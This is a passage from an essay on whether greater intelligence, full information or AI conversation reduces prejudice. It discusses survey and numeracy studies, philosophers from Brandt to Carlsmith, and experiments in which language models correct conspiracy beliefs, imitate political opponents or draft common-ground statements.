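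Blunt questions may miss a good deal of prejudice, however. *We Need to Talk About Racism* compares racial attitudes among 2,530 white Americans. About a quarter of the sample held old-fashioned racist views, and graduates made up 24 percent of this group. Nearly two-thirds held "color-blind" views, which play down the importance of race in people's lives, and graduates made up 33 percent of that group. Many people consider color-blind views respectable, and whether they amount to prejudice is disputed, but graduates seem to avoid them much less than they avoid old-fashioned racism, which everyone recognises as prejudice.

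People can also absorb the opinions of their time without pretending. Someone good at learning might have sincerely believed the racial theories of 1920 but would reject them today. This seems to me to best explain the difference between the generations, though it does not explain why the highest scorers of 1910 rejected segregation more often than their contemporaries.

### Skill in defence of a view

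In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested whether people use their skill with numbers to defend what they already believe. They gave about 1,100 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study tested a cream for skin rashes. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because 75 percent of the patients who used it improved, against 84 percent of those who did not. Someone who looks only at the biggest number, 223, could wrongly conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers gave the right answer more often.

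Other participants were told that the same numbers showed whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Liberals now tended to miss the correct answer when it implied that the ban had failed, and conservatives when it implied that the ban had worked. Kahan and colleagues found that this bias was larger among more numerate people, though it should be smaller if political disagreement about evidence comes from poor understanding. The less numerate were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the most numerate were 45 points more likely.

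Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people use their skill selectively. They accept the tempting answer when they like it, but check the percentages and find the mistake when they don't. The researchers attribute this to people's wish to keep their beliefs in line with their political group's. The selectiveness could also be partly reasonable, since a result that contradicts what people think they know deserves a more careful check.

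Later research has left the finding in doubt. An experiment with 504 Australian adults found the same pattern with data about climate change. But when Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2021, using an analysis they had fixed in advance, they did not find clear evidence that the bias grew with numeracy. It is therefore safer to conclude that skill with numbers does not reliably protect people from political bias than that it makes the bias worse. The original experiment measured how people read a table about gun control, not how they felt about their opponents.

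If the numerate participants went wrong because checking takes effort, a superintelligence would have little trouble, since it could check every table with almost no effort. But if they went wrong because they wanted a particular answer, a superintelligence that wanted the same answer could find better arguments for it, including ones that nobody else could refute.

### Minds outside the human range

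These correlations cannot simply be extended to a superintelligence. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so a machine that far surpassed everyone would have no meaningful score. Even among humans, the relationship is not always linear. In Wodtke's data, support for racial preferences fell from the lowest-scoring third to the middle third, then rose in the highest.

The tests are also narrow. Wodtke used a vocabulary test, and Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that the measure he and Crawford used was essentially one too, though it correlates fairly well with other measures of ability. Pinker's argument is about abstract reasoning, and vocabulary scores rose least. This is less of a problem for Wodtke's findings, because he got very similar results from an abstract reasoning test that the survey included in 1994.

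A greater difficulty is that the people in these studies differ in ability but have much the same basic motives. They all want to belong to a group, and nearly all feel pain, affection and fear. *Personality traits are directly associated with anti-black prejudice in the United States* draws on two national samples totalling 5,615 participants and attributes differences in prejudice partly to feelings of threat, a desire for dominance and political identity. An AI might have none of these motives, or it might have others that no human has. Comparing more and less intelligent people therefore provides little evidence about what an AI would want. A link between intelligence and kindness in most humans would also be compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because the two might not go together in other possible minds.

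Some very intelligent people are prejudiced, which counts against the claim that intelligence always removes prejudice. An optimist can reply that prejudice would disappear at some level of intelligence no human has reached. Surveys of humans could neither refute nor support this reply.

The surveys also don't show what would happen if AI made everyone better at reasoning. More intelligent white Americans may be more tolerant partly because they have secure jobs and don't fear competition. If so, raising everyone's intelligence would leave just as many people competing for the best jobs, and those near the bottom might feel as threatened as before. But if intelligence helps people see things from another person's point of view, raising it could make everyone more tolerant.

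Pinker's second assumption is that reasoners live among others who can affect their well-being. A superintelligence that no human could harm or help would have no need to justify itself to us, so the argument from self-protection would give it no reason to consider our interests. People who used it as an adviser could still hurt one another. The escalator of reason is therefore more promising for them than for the machine, provided that they ask it to find flaws in their own views as often as they ask it for arguments against their opponents.

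## The bigot who has all the facts

Suppose someone asked an AI to find every flaw in his opinion of a minority and then accepted every correction. He might lose his hostility, or he might remain hostile without making any mistake of fact or logic. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the second outcome is possible. Their examples rarely involve machines, because the question is how far facts and logic can change a desire, regardless of who supplies them.

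A single case makes their arguments easier to compare. Martin, a fictional man, despises an ethnic minority in his town. He avoids its members, votes to keep them out of his district and is pleased to hear when one of them fails.

### Facing the facts repeatedly

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which, as Loeb (1995) quotes him, means roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they can affect the desire. Nobody may praise him, shame him or use their authority over him, because Brandt wants to see the effect of the facts alone. Brandt also recommended this test for ordinary decisions. In an example that Velleman (1988) retells in *Brandt's Definition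 of "Good"*, a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer it after the therapy.

Telling Martin the facts once would not be enough, because feelings often outlast the beliefs that produced them. Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning, which holds that people acquire likes and dislikes by associating things with pleasure or pain, and lose them when the association repeatedly fails. A woman who learned to fear dogs as a child may flinch at her neighbour's spaniel even though she knows it is harmless, until the fear fades after enough uneventful meetings.

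Brandt described four ways in which desires and aversions go wrong, and Martin can have a hostility of each kind. He resents the minority because he falsely believes that the council gives its members houses ahead of everyone else. This resentment should fade as he repeatedly goes over the real waiting list. He also finds the minority's food and music disgusting. He learned this disgust from his parents, who pulled faces at both when he was small, before he had tasted the food or heard the music. Brandt thought that cultures create many artificial aversions like this, which contact with the thing itself would never have produced. Martin should lose his disgust if he eats the food often enough and remembers where the feeling came from. If he turns out to hate the taste, he will keep his aversion to the food, but it won't extend to the minority.

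When Martin was nine, a boy from the minority beat him up, and he has felt uneasy around its members ever since. He has generalised from an untypical example. If he regularly reminded himself of the hundreds of members who have never hurt him, his unease should shrink until it covered only bullies. He also grew up poor, people looked down on him, and he now craves respect so much that he likes having somebody beneath him. Brandt thought that early deprivation could inflate a desire, and that the desire should shrink once the person fully realised that the deprivation was over. Martin now has a good job and his neighbours admire him. Dwelling on this might reduce his craving to an ordinary wish for status, though even that can make someone glad to have others beneath him.

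If vivid reflection works as Brandt expected, the therapy therefore looks promising against a good deal of real prejudice. Therapists often treat phobias successfully by exposing patients to what they fear, although the fear can return in a new setting. But patients with phobias usually want to lose them, whereas Martin may enjoy his contempt and not want the treatment.

Brandt does not claim that these four mistakes produce every hostility. Suppose Martin also wants his own people to run the town simply because they are his own, and has no illusions about their merits. If this wish survives the therapy, it is rational by Brandt's definition. So is a hatred so deeply ingrained that no amount of reflection could shift it. "Rational" here means only that a desire survived the therapy, and Brandt's definition gives us no way to predict whether Martin's will. The result may also change as science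 advances because, as Murphy (1999) points out, Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, while other philosophers require full information. A machine that established more facts would give the therapy more facts to use.

Brandt hoped to show that rational people would support a moral code designed for everyone's welfare. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that whether someone would choose such a code depends mainly on whether she was benevolent to begin with, and little on the therapy. If that is right, a Martin without benevolence would come out of the therapy with fewer false beliefs and a clearer idea of how to get the town he wants.

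### Consistent hatred

The British philosopher R. M. Hare had earlier tried to argue people out of hatred by logic. *Freedom and Reason* (1963) starts from the meaning of "ought". Anyone who says that something ought to happen commits himself to the same judgement about every case with the same general features, whatever his own position in it. If he is sincere, he also wants people to act on that judgement. So if Martin says that the town ought to expel the minority, he must want it to expel him too if he turns out to belong to the minority. Hardly anyone wants that, and anyone who doesn't must give up the claim that expulsion is right.

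Something close to Hare's thought experiment happened to Csanád Szegedi, a leading member of the Hungarian far-right party Jobbik, who learned that his grandmother was a Jewish survivor of Auschwitz. He left the party in 2012 and later began to practise Judaism. His case suggests that even a committed antisemite may not accept his own principles when they apply to him, though he had reasons to leave that were unrelated to logic.

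Hare admitted that his argument could not move everyone. A Nazi who believes that Jews ought to die could learn that he is of Jewish descent and conclude that he and his family should die too. Hare calls such a person a fanatic because he puts an ideal, a world without Jews, above everyone's interests, including his own. His position is therefore consistent. More information would not obviously change his mind, because he has already accepted what should have been the hardest fact for him.

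Martin can escape Hare's argument more easily by no longer saying "ought". If he says only that he hates these people and means to get rid of them, he makes no moral claim that Hare's logic could extend to his own case. But bigots usually want to be in the right, so the argument may have more influence in practice than its logic guarantees.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981) Hare argued that knowledge makes the fanatic's position harder to hold. If Martin fully knows what expulsion is like for a victim, Hare claimed, he must now want not to suffer it if he were in the victim's place, and want this as strongly as the victim does. Suppose Martin's wish to expel the minority has a strength of 100, and each of 60 victims wishes to stay with a strength of 20. A fully informed Martin looking for a rule he could accept in every position would have to weigh 100 against 1,200, and would let them stay. Only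 a fanatic whose ideal outweighed his victims' combined wishes could still choose expulsion, and Hare doubted that real people have ideals that strong.

But this assumes more than information. Martin may know exactly how strong all sixty wishes are, and may want to be spared if he ever became a victim himself. He has a reason to add up the wishes only if he is already willing to judge from everyone's position at once. Hare would say he must do so to make a moral judgement, but Martin can decline to make one.

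Sharon Street treats consistent people with terrible values as a normal consequence of her theory. Her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", who have bizarre values but know all the ordinary facts and never contradict themselves. One of them spends his life counting blades of grass. Another, an example the philosopher Allan Gibbard also uses, is a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Street argues, roughly, that what someone has reason to do depends on what he values and on the facts. He can therefore be wrong about how to get what he values, or hold values that conflict. Caligula makes neither mistake, and nothing he values counts against torture, so he has good reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing it. His victims, who value other things, have good reason to stop him.

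The example shows at most that such a mind is possible. A mind with a single overriding aim is not very human, and Martin has many aims. Suppose his daughter, whom he loves, marries a man from the minority. His values now conflict, so reasoning could lead him to change them, whereas Caligula never faces such a conflict. But Martin could become consistent either by welcoming his son-in-law or by disowning his daughter, and consistency does not favour either choice. People like Martin may more often choose their daughters, but if so, that's because of how much they love them.

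Moral realists believe that some moral truths hold whatever anyone values, so they can say that Caligula doesn't know an important fact, that cruelty is wrong. Street answers that if such truths were independent of our values, we would have no reason to think our values matched them. We would be like people who assume they hold the winning lottery ticket, and would probably be as bad as Caligula at recognising the truth. The blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011) rejects the comparison. We give every lottery ticket the same chance of winning because we know how the draw works, but nothing obliges us to give every possible moral system the same chance of being true. That seems a fair defence of our confidence that Caligula is wrong, but it would not make him less cruel. If "all the facts" includes moral ones, an all-knowing Martin knows that his hatred is wrong, and the realist still has to explain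 why knowing this would matter to him.

### Whether perfect reasoning leads to agreement

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that to believe you have a reason to do something is to believe you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Someone who believes this about an action but has no desire to do it is incoherent. So if Martin came to believe that a fully rational version of himself would want him to treat the minority decently, he would be irrational not to want to.

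The crucial question is then what the fully rational Martin would want. Smith held that all fully rational people would agree. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes him as saying that such agreement is "required for the truth of normative reason claims" and that we can have "some confidence" in it. If Smith were right, Street's Caligula could not be fully rational.

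Smith's idea of full rationality includes much more than information. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and every relevant true one, but also makes his desires as coherent and unified as he can, much as a scientist tries to bring scattered observations under one law. He may drop old desires and acquire new ones as a result. Smith's hope that everyone would converge on the same desires rests partly on the history of moral argument, which has helped to produce wide agreement on questions that once divided people, such as slavery. He thought disagreement often persists because some people refuse to reason, as when they simply defer to a religious authority.

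This history is encouraging about human beings, but everyone in it had human sympathies, so we can learn little from it about Caligula. Greater unity also does not always mean greater tolerance. Suppose Martin despises one immigrant group but likes another that has the same customs and arrived in the same decade. He could unify his attitudes by liking both groups or by despising both. To rule out the second, Smith would need to show that decent attitudes fit together better than hateful ones, and information about the two groups does not show that. Sobel argues that Smith did not justify his claim that reasons require agreement or his confidence that rational people would agree.

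In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith argues that his book was wrong about what makes a desire for something in itself open to criticism, and that studying what it is to be an agent gives a better answer. Since the book, he has developed the view that an ideal agent must have certain desires just because it is one, including desires to help other agents have the ability to reason and not to interfere with their use of it. Martin's hostility would then make him a defective agent, as bluntness makes a knife defective. In *Constitutivism*, David Enoch applies his "shmagency" objection to this view. If being an agent commits Martin to helping people he hates, he can say that he would rather be a shmagent, who acts and plans much as agents do but without that commitment. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* offers a limited defence of Smith against another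 critic, Michael Bukowski, who thinks Smith cannot defend several of the premises he needs. Philosophers have not settled whether a perfect reasoner must care about others.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to show that Martin is already committed to valuing his neighbours' humanity. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, Martin needs reasons, and he gets them from identities he values, such as being a father, a carpenter or a loyal son of the town. He could give up any one of these, but he needs some such identity because he is human, and human beings cannot act without reasons. In taking any of them seriously he therefore values his own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so if Martin treats his own humanity as a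 source of reasons, he has to value his neighbours' humanity too.

Martin can resist the argument at two points without getting any fact wrong. He needs oxygen to be a father, but that does not make him value oxygen for its own sake, and he may say the same of his humanity. He may also understand the minority's reasons without sharing them, as a chess player understands why his opponent wants to take his queen. Walden says Korsgaard and Street disagree about how much we can learn from practical reasoning "as such". Korsgaard derives specific duties from it, while Street thinks it commits people to hardly anything and that their reasons depend on the values they happen to have.

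The philosopher G. A. Cohen put a related objection to Korsgaard in a commentary in the same book. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound by it as others feel bound by morality. Korsgaard accepted that the code binds him in a way, but said that if he reflected far enough he would find a deeper obligation to give it up. If her argument is sound, a Martin who reasoned perfectly could not deny that his neighbours matter. He might still dislike them, since respecting someone's humanity doesn't require enjoying their company, but he would have to stop voting to keep them out.

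### More than one informed self

All these arguments assume that there could be only one fully informed Martin. Philosophers have examined this assumption closely because many of them hold a full-information account of what is good for a person. In Peter Railton's version, which Loeb also quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he knew his situation fully and vividly and made no mistakes in reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts. An AI that knew enough might be able to work out what Martin's Advisor would tell him about his hatred. But the accounts concern Martin's own good, so the Advisor might tell him to drop the hatred because it was spoiling his evenings, without any concern for the minority.

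Enoch doubts that someone who thinks desires create values has any reason to consult an improved self. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. We keep the battery charged because the watch is supposed to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and a better battery would be pointless. Sobel replies that informed desires deserve more authority because they respond to what the options are really like. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't affect her choice. Martin's resentment about housing is a response to something that isn't happening, so Sobel's reply explains why that resentment should carry less weight. But the reply gives no reason to discount a dislike that remains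 when Martin sees the minority accurately.

Fifteen years earlier, however, Sobel (1994) had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach was unworkable. Some facts about a life seem knowable only by living it. A fully informed Martin would need to know what it is like to be one of the people he despises, and also what it is like to despise them with an easy conscience. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument on LessWrong, distinguishes two ways to acquire this knowledge. If the informed Martin lives the lives one after another and remembers them, his years as a victim of contempt prevent him from feeling contempt as the original Martin does. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he may judge the same life differently at different times, and it is unclear which judgement should count.

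The reconstruction replies that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no moral theory could provide, so his argument would refute every theory. One commenter suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life is better for him. On that view, there might sometimes be no answer to whether a fully informed Martin would still hate, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

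Rosati's objections bear even more directly on prejudice. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between "a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness". Someone who chooses between these lives is deciding which feelings to cultivate and which to stifle. To appreciate both fully, an Advisor would have to be so changeable that no stable personality remained to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows this to be difficult to imagine but not impossible. He suggests that an account that required only what the person herself can know might avoid the problem. For Martin, such an account could leave out the very facts about other people's feelings that he cannot grasp.

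Understanding a feeling is different from sharing it, so full information might not end Martin's hatred. A skilled torturer has to know what his victim fears most, and the knowledge makes him crueller. Rosati's other point is that an Advisor needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. If Martin had to feel with the people he insults to know how much his insults hurt, that empathy might end his hatred. But the process that gave it to him would be altering his character as well as informing him, and Rosati doubts that the changed Martin would have authority over the man he is now. In Norlin's summary, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would want her to.

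How Martin learns the facts may also affect the result. Velleman objects to Brandt that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how he represents them, so considering all the facts vividly does not determine which desires he will end up with. A table of assaults committed by members of the minority and a film of one such assault might both be accurate, but the film would probably make Martin angrier. If he also watched a film about every member of the minority who had never hurt anyone, it might make him less angry, or it might just bore him.

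Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises the same problem about order. Someone who eventually learns everything may still end up with different values depending on which book he read or whom he met first. If Martin reads the memoirs of refugees before he reads the crime reports, he may see the crimes as the acts of a desperate few. If he reads the crime reports first, he may see the memoirs as excuses. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist can see this as brainwashing before he reads the novel, but once it has made him an egoist, he will say it helped him see the truth. If values depend on what an informed person would want, no independent standard settles who is right. The egoist's approval proves little, because many procedures, including brainwashing, could produce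 a person who approves of them.

This objection applies equally to changes for the better. If a hundred hours of vivid exposure made Martin love his neighbours, they would have good reason to be glad, but the change alone would not prove that his earlier hatred was an error. Exposure might have worked on him as the novel worked on the altruist. To call the change a correction, we would have to point to something he had got wrong, such as the waiting list for houses, or rely on a moral argument like Korsgaard's.

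Carlsmith allows that informed selves could still be useful advisers, since the various people he might become could agree on a good deal, if not everything. He thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his life doing it. Most of the fully informed Martins might likewise give up hatred, particularly if Martin began with some kindness. That hope is reasonable for a man with mixed feelings, but much weaker for someone who is kind only to his own group, and weaker still for Hare's fanatic.

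Some people would like to be rid of their own malice. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. He asks why a desire about one's desires should outrank the others. Giving such desires priority might favor Harriet's better self, but it would give a worse result for a different version of Martin, who feels an occasional pang of sympathy for the minority and is ashamed of it as weakness. An AI that helped each of them become the person they wished to be would make Harriet kinder and Martin more ruthless.

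A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that his friend would not have to obey such a self. What he would want under ideal conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. Martin could reject a kinder version of himself in the same way.

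## AI conversations meant to reduce hostility

Richard Brandt imagined a man going over the facts about a group vividly and repeatedly. Since 2024, psychologists have tested a much shorter method on real people, who talk to a language model for five to fifteen minutes and then report what they believe or feel. In some conversations, the AI corrects a false belief about a group. In others, it plays a member of the group or encourages people to count outsiders as part of their own group. One system only drafts statements that opponents might all accept.

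### Correcting a belief

This research began with conspiracy theories. Psychologists had thought evidence would rarely change people's belief in them, because the belief seems to meet emotional needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested that earlier attempts to change people's minds had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each participant's reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent, even among people who held the theory deeply, and the effect lasted at least two months.

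Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the paper's public data. The team released corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 participants with complete answers, and the reduction is still about 20 percent.

Later experiments suggest that these conversations change minds mainly through the facts they present. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 American election. An AI that tailored its arguments to their values did no better than one that tailored only the information, and the firmest believers changed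 their minds the most. These results give some support to optimism about AI. By Allport's test, a person who gives up a belief on hearing the evidence was mistaken rather than prejudiced, and this seems to be true of many people whom psychologists had thought could not be persuaded.

But someone can stop believing the moon landing was faked without feeling any differently about a group of people. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied beliefs about Jews in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published the study. Its 1,224 American participants each believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to refute it. A second group talked to the same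 model about working from home, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

Believers gave widely varying reasons for the "Great Replacement", a theory about a plot to replace white Christians, and 60 percent of the claims they made in support of it came from only one participant each. A single leaflet could not answer them all, but an AI can answer each person separately. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 13 points further in the first group than in the second, and 9 points further than in the third. Average confidence in the theory was 82 before the conversation and 67 after it, so the typical participant still leaned towards believing it.

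Their feelings towards Jews changed much less. Across the whole sample, the conversation raised favourability by about one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. One reason is that most participants believed an antisemitic theory but had not reported disliking Jews beforehand. Only 266 of the 1,224 had rated Jews below 50, and among those 266 favourability rose by about 7 points.

Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs help to cause the prejudice, since weakening the beliefs weakened the dislike. This seems right for part of the prejudice, but the effect on belief was somewhat smaller among the most antisemitic participants, and a gain of 7 points still leaves most of them with an unfavourable view of Jews. If the dislike came entirely from the false belief, the two should fall together, but nobody has yet removed such a belief completely and measured the remaining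 dislike.

### Talking to a stand-in

Allport thought that people from different groups would become less prejudiced by meeting if they met as equals, cooperated towards a common goal and had institutional support. Pettigrew and Tropp later combined more than 500 studies and found that contact usually does reduce prejudice, even when some of these conditions are missing. It works partly by teaching people about the other group, but more by making them less anxious and more empathetic. However, contact is difficult to arrange in practice because people who dislike a group avoid it.

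Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, measured how strongly Americans avoid their political opponents. They asked 608 Democrats and Republicans to choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period spent thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of this period until each participant found the two options equally unpleasant. The period averaged nearly 10 minutes when the opponent was human and 5 minutes when a chatbot played the opponent.

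In a second study, 500 people estimated what the other party thought about environmentally friendly products. The average Republican moderately favoured such products, but Democrats thought Republicans opposed them. The participants then spent ten minutes putting questions about environmental policy to a chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. Their estimates improved, and their warmth towards the other party rose by about 4 points out of 100. Those whose estimates improved most also tended to warm most.

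That study had no control group, so a third study randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to the imitation Republican, debate cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or play the arcade game Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans 29 out of 100, and the other two rated them 17. The difference is large for a ten-minute chat, though 29 is still a cold rating.

A fourth study, with 1,069 people, measured behaviour. After five minutes with a chatbot, participants had to choose between talking to a real opponent and thinking about death for three minutes, and then had to do what they had chosen. Of those whose chatbot had imitated an opponent, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The study did not test whether participants treated opponents any better.

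The chatbots were not accurate. The one imitating a Republican was more hostile to green products than real Republicans are, but it was still closer to the truth than Democrats' own guesses were. A superintelligence that knew exactly what each party thought could presumably correct more of the error. Whether this made people feel warmer toward the other party would depend on what it told them. Democrats had underestimated how much Republicans agreed with them, so the truth was good news to them. Where a group's real views are worse than its opponents suppose, accurate information could increase hostility, much as it widened the gap between men and women in the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues.

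Lira Luttges and colleagues think chatbots reduce hostility mainly by supplying information, unlike human contact. They cite an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in which pairs of opponents who discussed their idea of a perfect day liked the other side more afterwards, while pairs who debated their disagreements did not. Talking to a machine may make such disagreements easier to discuss because nobody is judging you. When another AI rated the conversations, the chatbots imitating opponents differed from those discussing cats and dogs more in how often they contradicted a stereotype than in how friendly they were. But the researchers never varied friendliness and information separately, so this explanation is still a guess.

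In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot to represent particular people. Three Chinese students at Japanese universities discussed how to prevent conflict in an imaginary international dormitory, and the researchers gave a language model the transcript and the students' accounts of themselves. Seventeen Japanese students then worked on the same problem in small groups. Nine could question the chatbot, while the other eight read a document with the same material.

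Both groups of students felt better about Chinese people afterwards on most measures. Anxiety about meeting Chinese students fell by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale among those who used the chatbot and by 0.3 among the readers, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The study also lacked a group that received no information, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice.

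The interviews revealed a possible drawback. The exercise was meant to have students imagine what the Chinese students would think, but some let the chatbot work it out for them. The readers expressed more sympathy for the Chinese students' own experiences. An AI that explained every group perfectly might leave people with less practice at understanding each other, but testing this would require a much larger study.

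### Redrawing the line between groups

Another approach tries to change whom people count as members of their own group, rather than their beliefs about outsiders. People tend to favour members of their own group, so they should also favour outsiders they come to see as fellow members. Psychologists call this the common ingroup identity model. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) tested it on 658 white, non-Latine Americans, who had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. GPT-4o argued to some participants that immigrants from Latin America and other Americans share a single identity, to others that immigrants can be both Latin American and American, and to a third set that the two groups are separate and hard to reconcile. A control group talked about technology.

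The first two conversations each made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The conversation that argued for a double identity also made people more likely to see immigrants that way. Neither conversation clearly made people more likely to see everyone as a single group.

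To measure behaviour, Jeboda and colleagues described three organisations that help immigrants and invited participants to leave an email address for each. People in the control group signed up for 0.27 of the three on average. After the conversations about a shared or double identity, the averages were 0.30 and 0.31, and these differences from the control group could easily be due to chance. Since hardly anyone signed up in any group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. People who had heard the argument for a shared identity did say they were more willing to act for immigrants, for instance by petitioning, but this result comes from one comparison among several, and there was no clear difference in the test across all four groups.

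Exclusions from the sample may also have skewed the results. Jeboda and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who could not say what the chatbot had mainly talked about. In the shared-identity group, 65 percent failed this check, often because they thought the topic had been double identity, so the researchers accepted either answer from that group. Even so, they excluded about a third of it, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the excluded participants were less sympathetic to immigrants, removing them would make the conversation look more effective than it was.

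The chatbot that stressed differences did not make people see immigrants as more separate. The participants were slightly left-leaning and had only one short conversation, so this is weak evidence that AI can unite people more easily than it can divide them. Thinking of immigrants as "us" does not necessarily help them. Jeboda and colleagues mention earlier research in which a shared identity improved attitudes to a disadvantaged group but weakened the motivation to act on its behalf, perhaps because people who feel everyone is already united see less need for change.

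### Agreeing on a text

The "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to help opponents find a statement they can agree on, not to make them like each other. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group in Britain writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express a common position, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to these predicted rankings and shows the group the winning draft. The members criticise it, and the machine produces a revised version in the same way.

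More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time. Their views also shifted, leaving groups less divided on the question than before. But Tessler and colleagues measured positions on policy, and people can converge on a policy without feeling any differently about immigrants or each other. The size of the shift also matters less here than in the other experiments, because the AI can help people who dislike each other reach an agreement even if nobody changes their mind.

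Hata and colleagues criticise systems of this kind because each side talks to a machine without engaging with the other, which leaves the anxiety and lack of empathy behind much prejudice unaddressed. They contrast this with an experiment by Sahab and colleagues in Afghanistan, in which an AI moderated live discussions between members of different ethnic groups and reduced their anxiety and prejudice. An AI can therefore mediate and improve feelings at the same time, at least when the people involved talk to each other.

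More intelligence should help an AI mediator, which could try thousands of drafts and find acceptable wordings that a human would miss. But in some disputes, no wording is acceptable to both sides. If one side wants the other to leave the country, no draft will satisfy both unless one of them first changes what it wants.

### Human conversations and how long the effects last

People were reducing prejudice through conversation before chatbots could. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran the best-known experiment, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in the Miami area. Canvassers went door to door and, in conversations of about ten minutes, asked voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. They talked with a comparison group about recycling. Among the 501 voters in the study, those who had talked about transgender people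 were less prejudiced against them than the comparison group for at least three months.

In a later paper, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman ran three experiments with 6,869 voters to test which part of the conversation mattered. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. Canvassers who also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, about 0.08 standard deviations.

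This seems to conflict with the finding that AI dialogues work through facts. Part of the explanation may be that a claim about a stolen election can be checked and refuted, whereas an attitude to immigrants does not depend on any one claim. An AI also knows more than a door-to-door volunteer and can answer whatever objection comes up.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders directly. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and earned more if they did well. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8 points out of 100, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Human persuaders who said they relied on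 stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But they chose their own approach and were not using Broockman and Kalla's method.

The last of these experiments measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

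Effects measured immediately after a conversation can mislead, because many later disappear. The table compares those immediate results with results from follow-ups with the same people.

| Conversation | Outcome | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refutes a conspiracy theory (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) | Belief | About 20% lower | Still lower after 2 months |
| AI refutes an antisemitic theory (Rabb and colleagues) | Belief | 13 points lower | Still lower after about 5 weeks |
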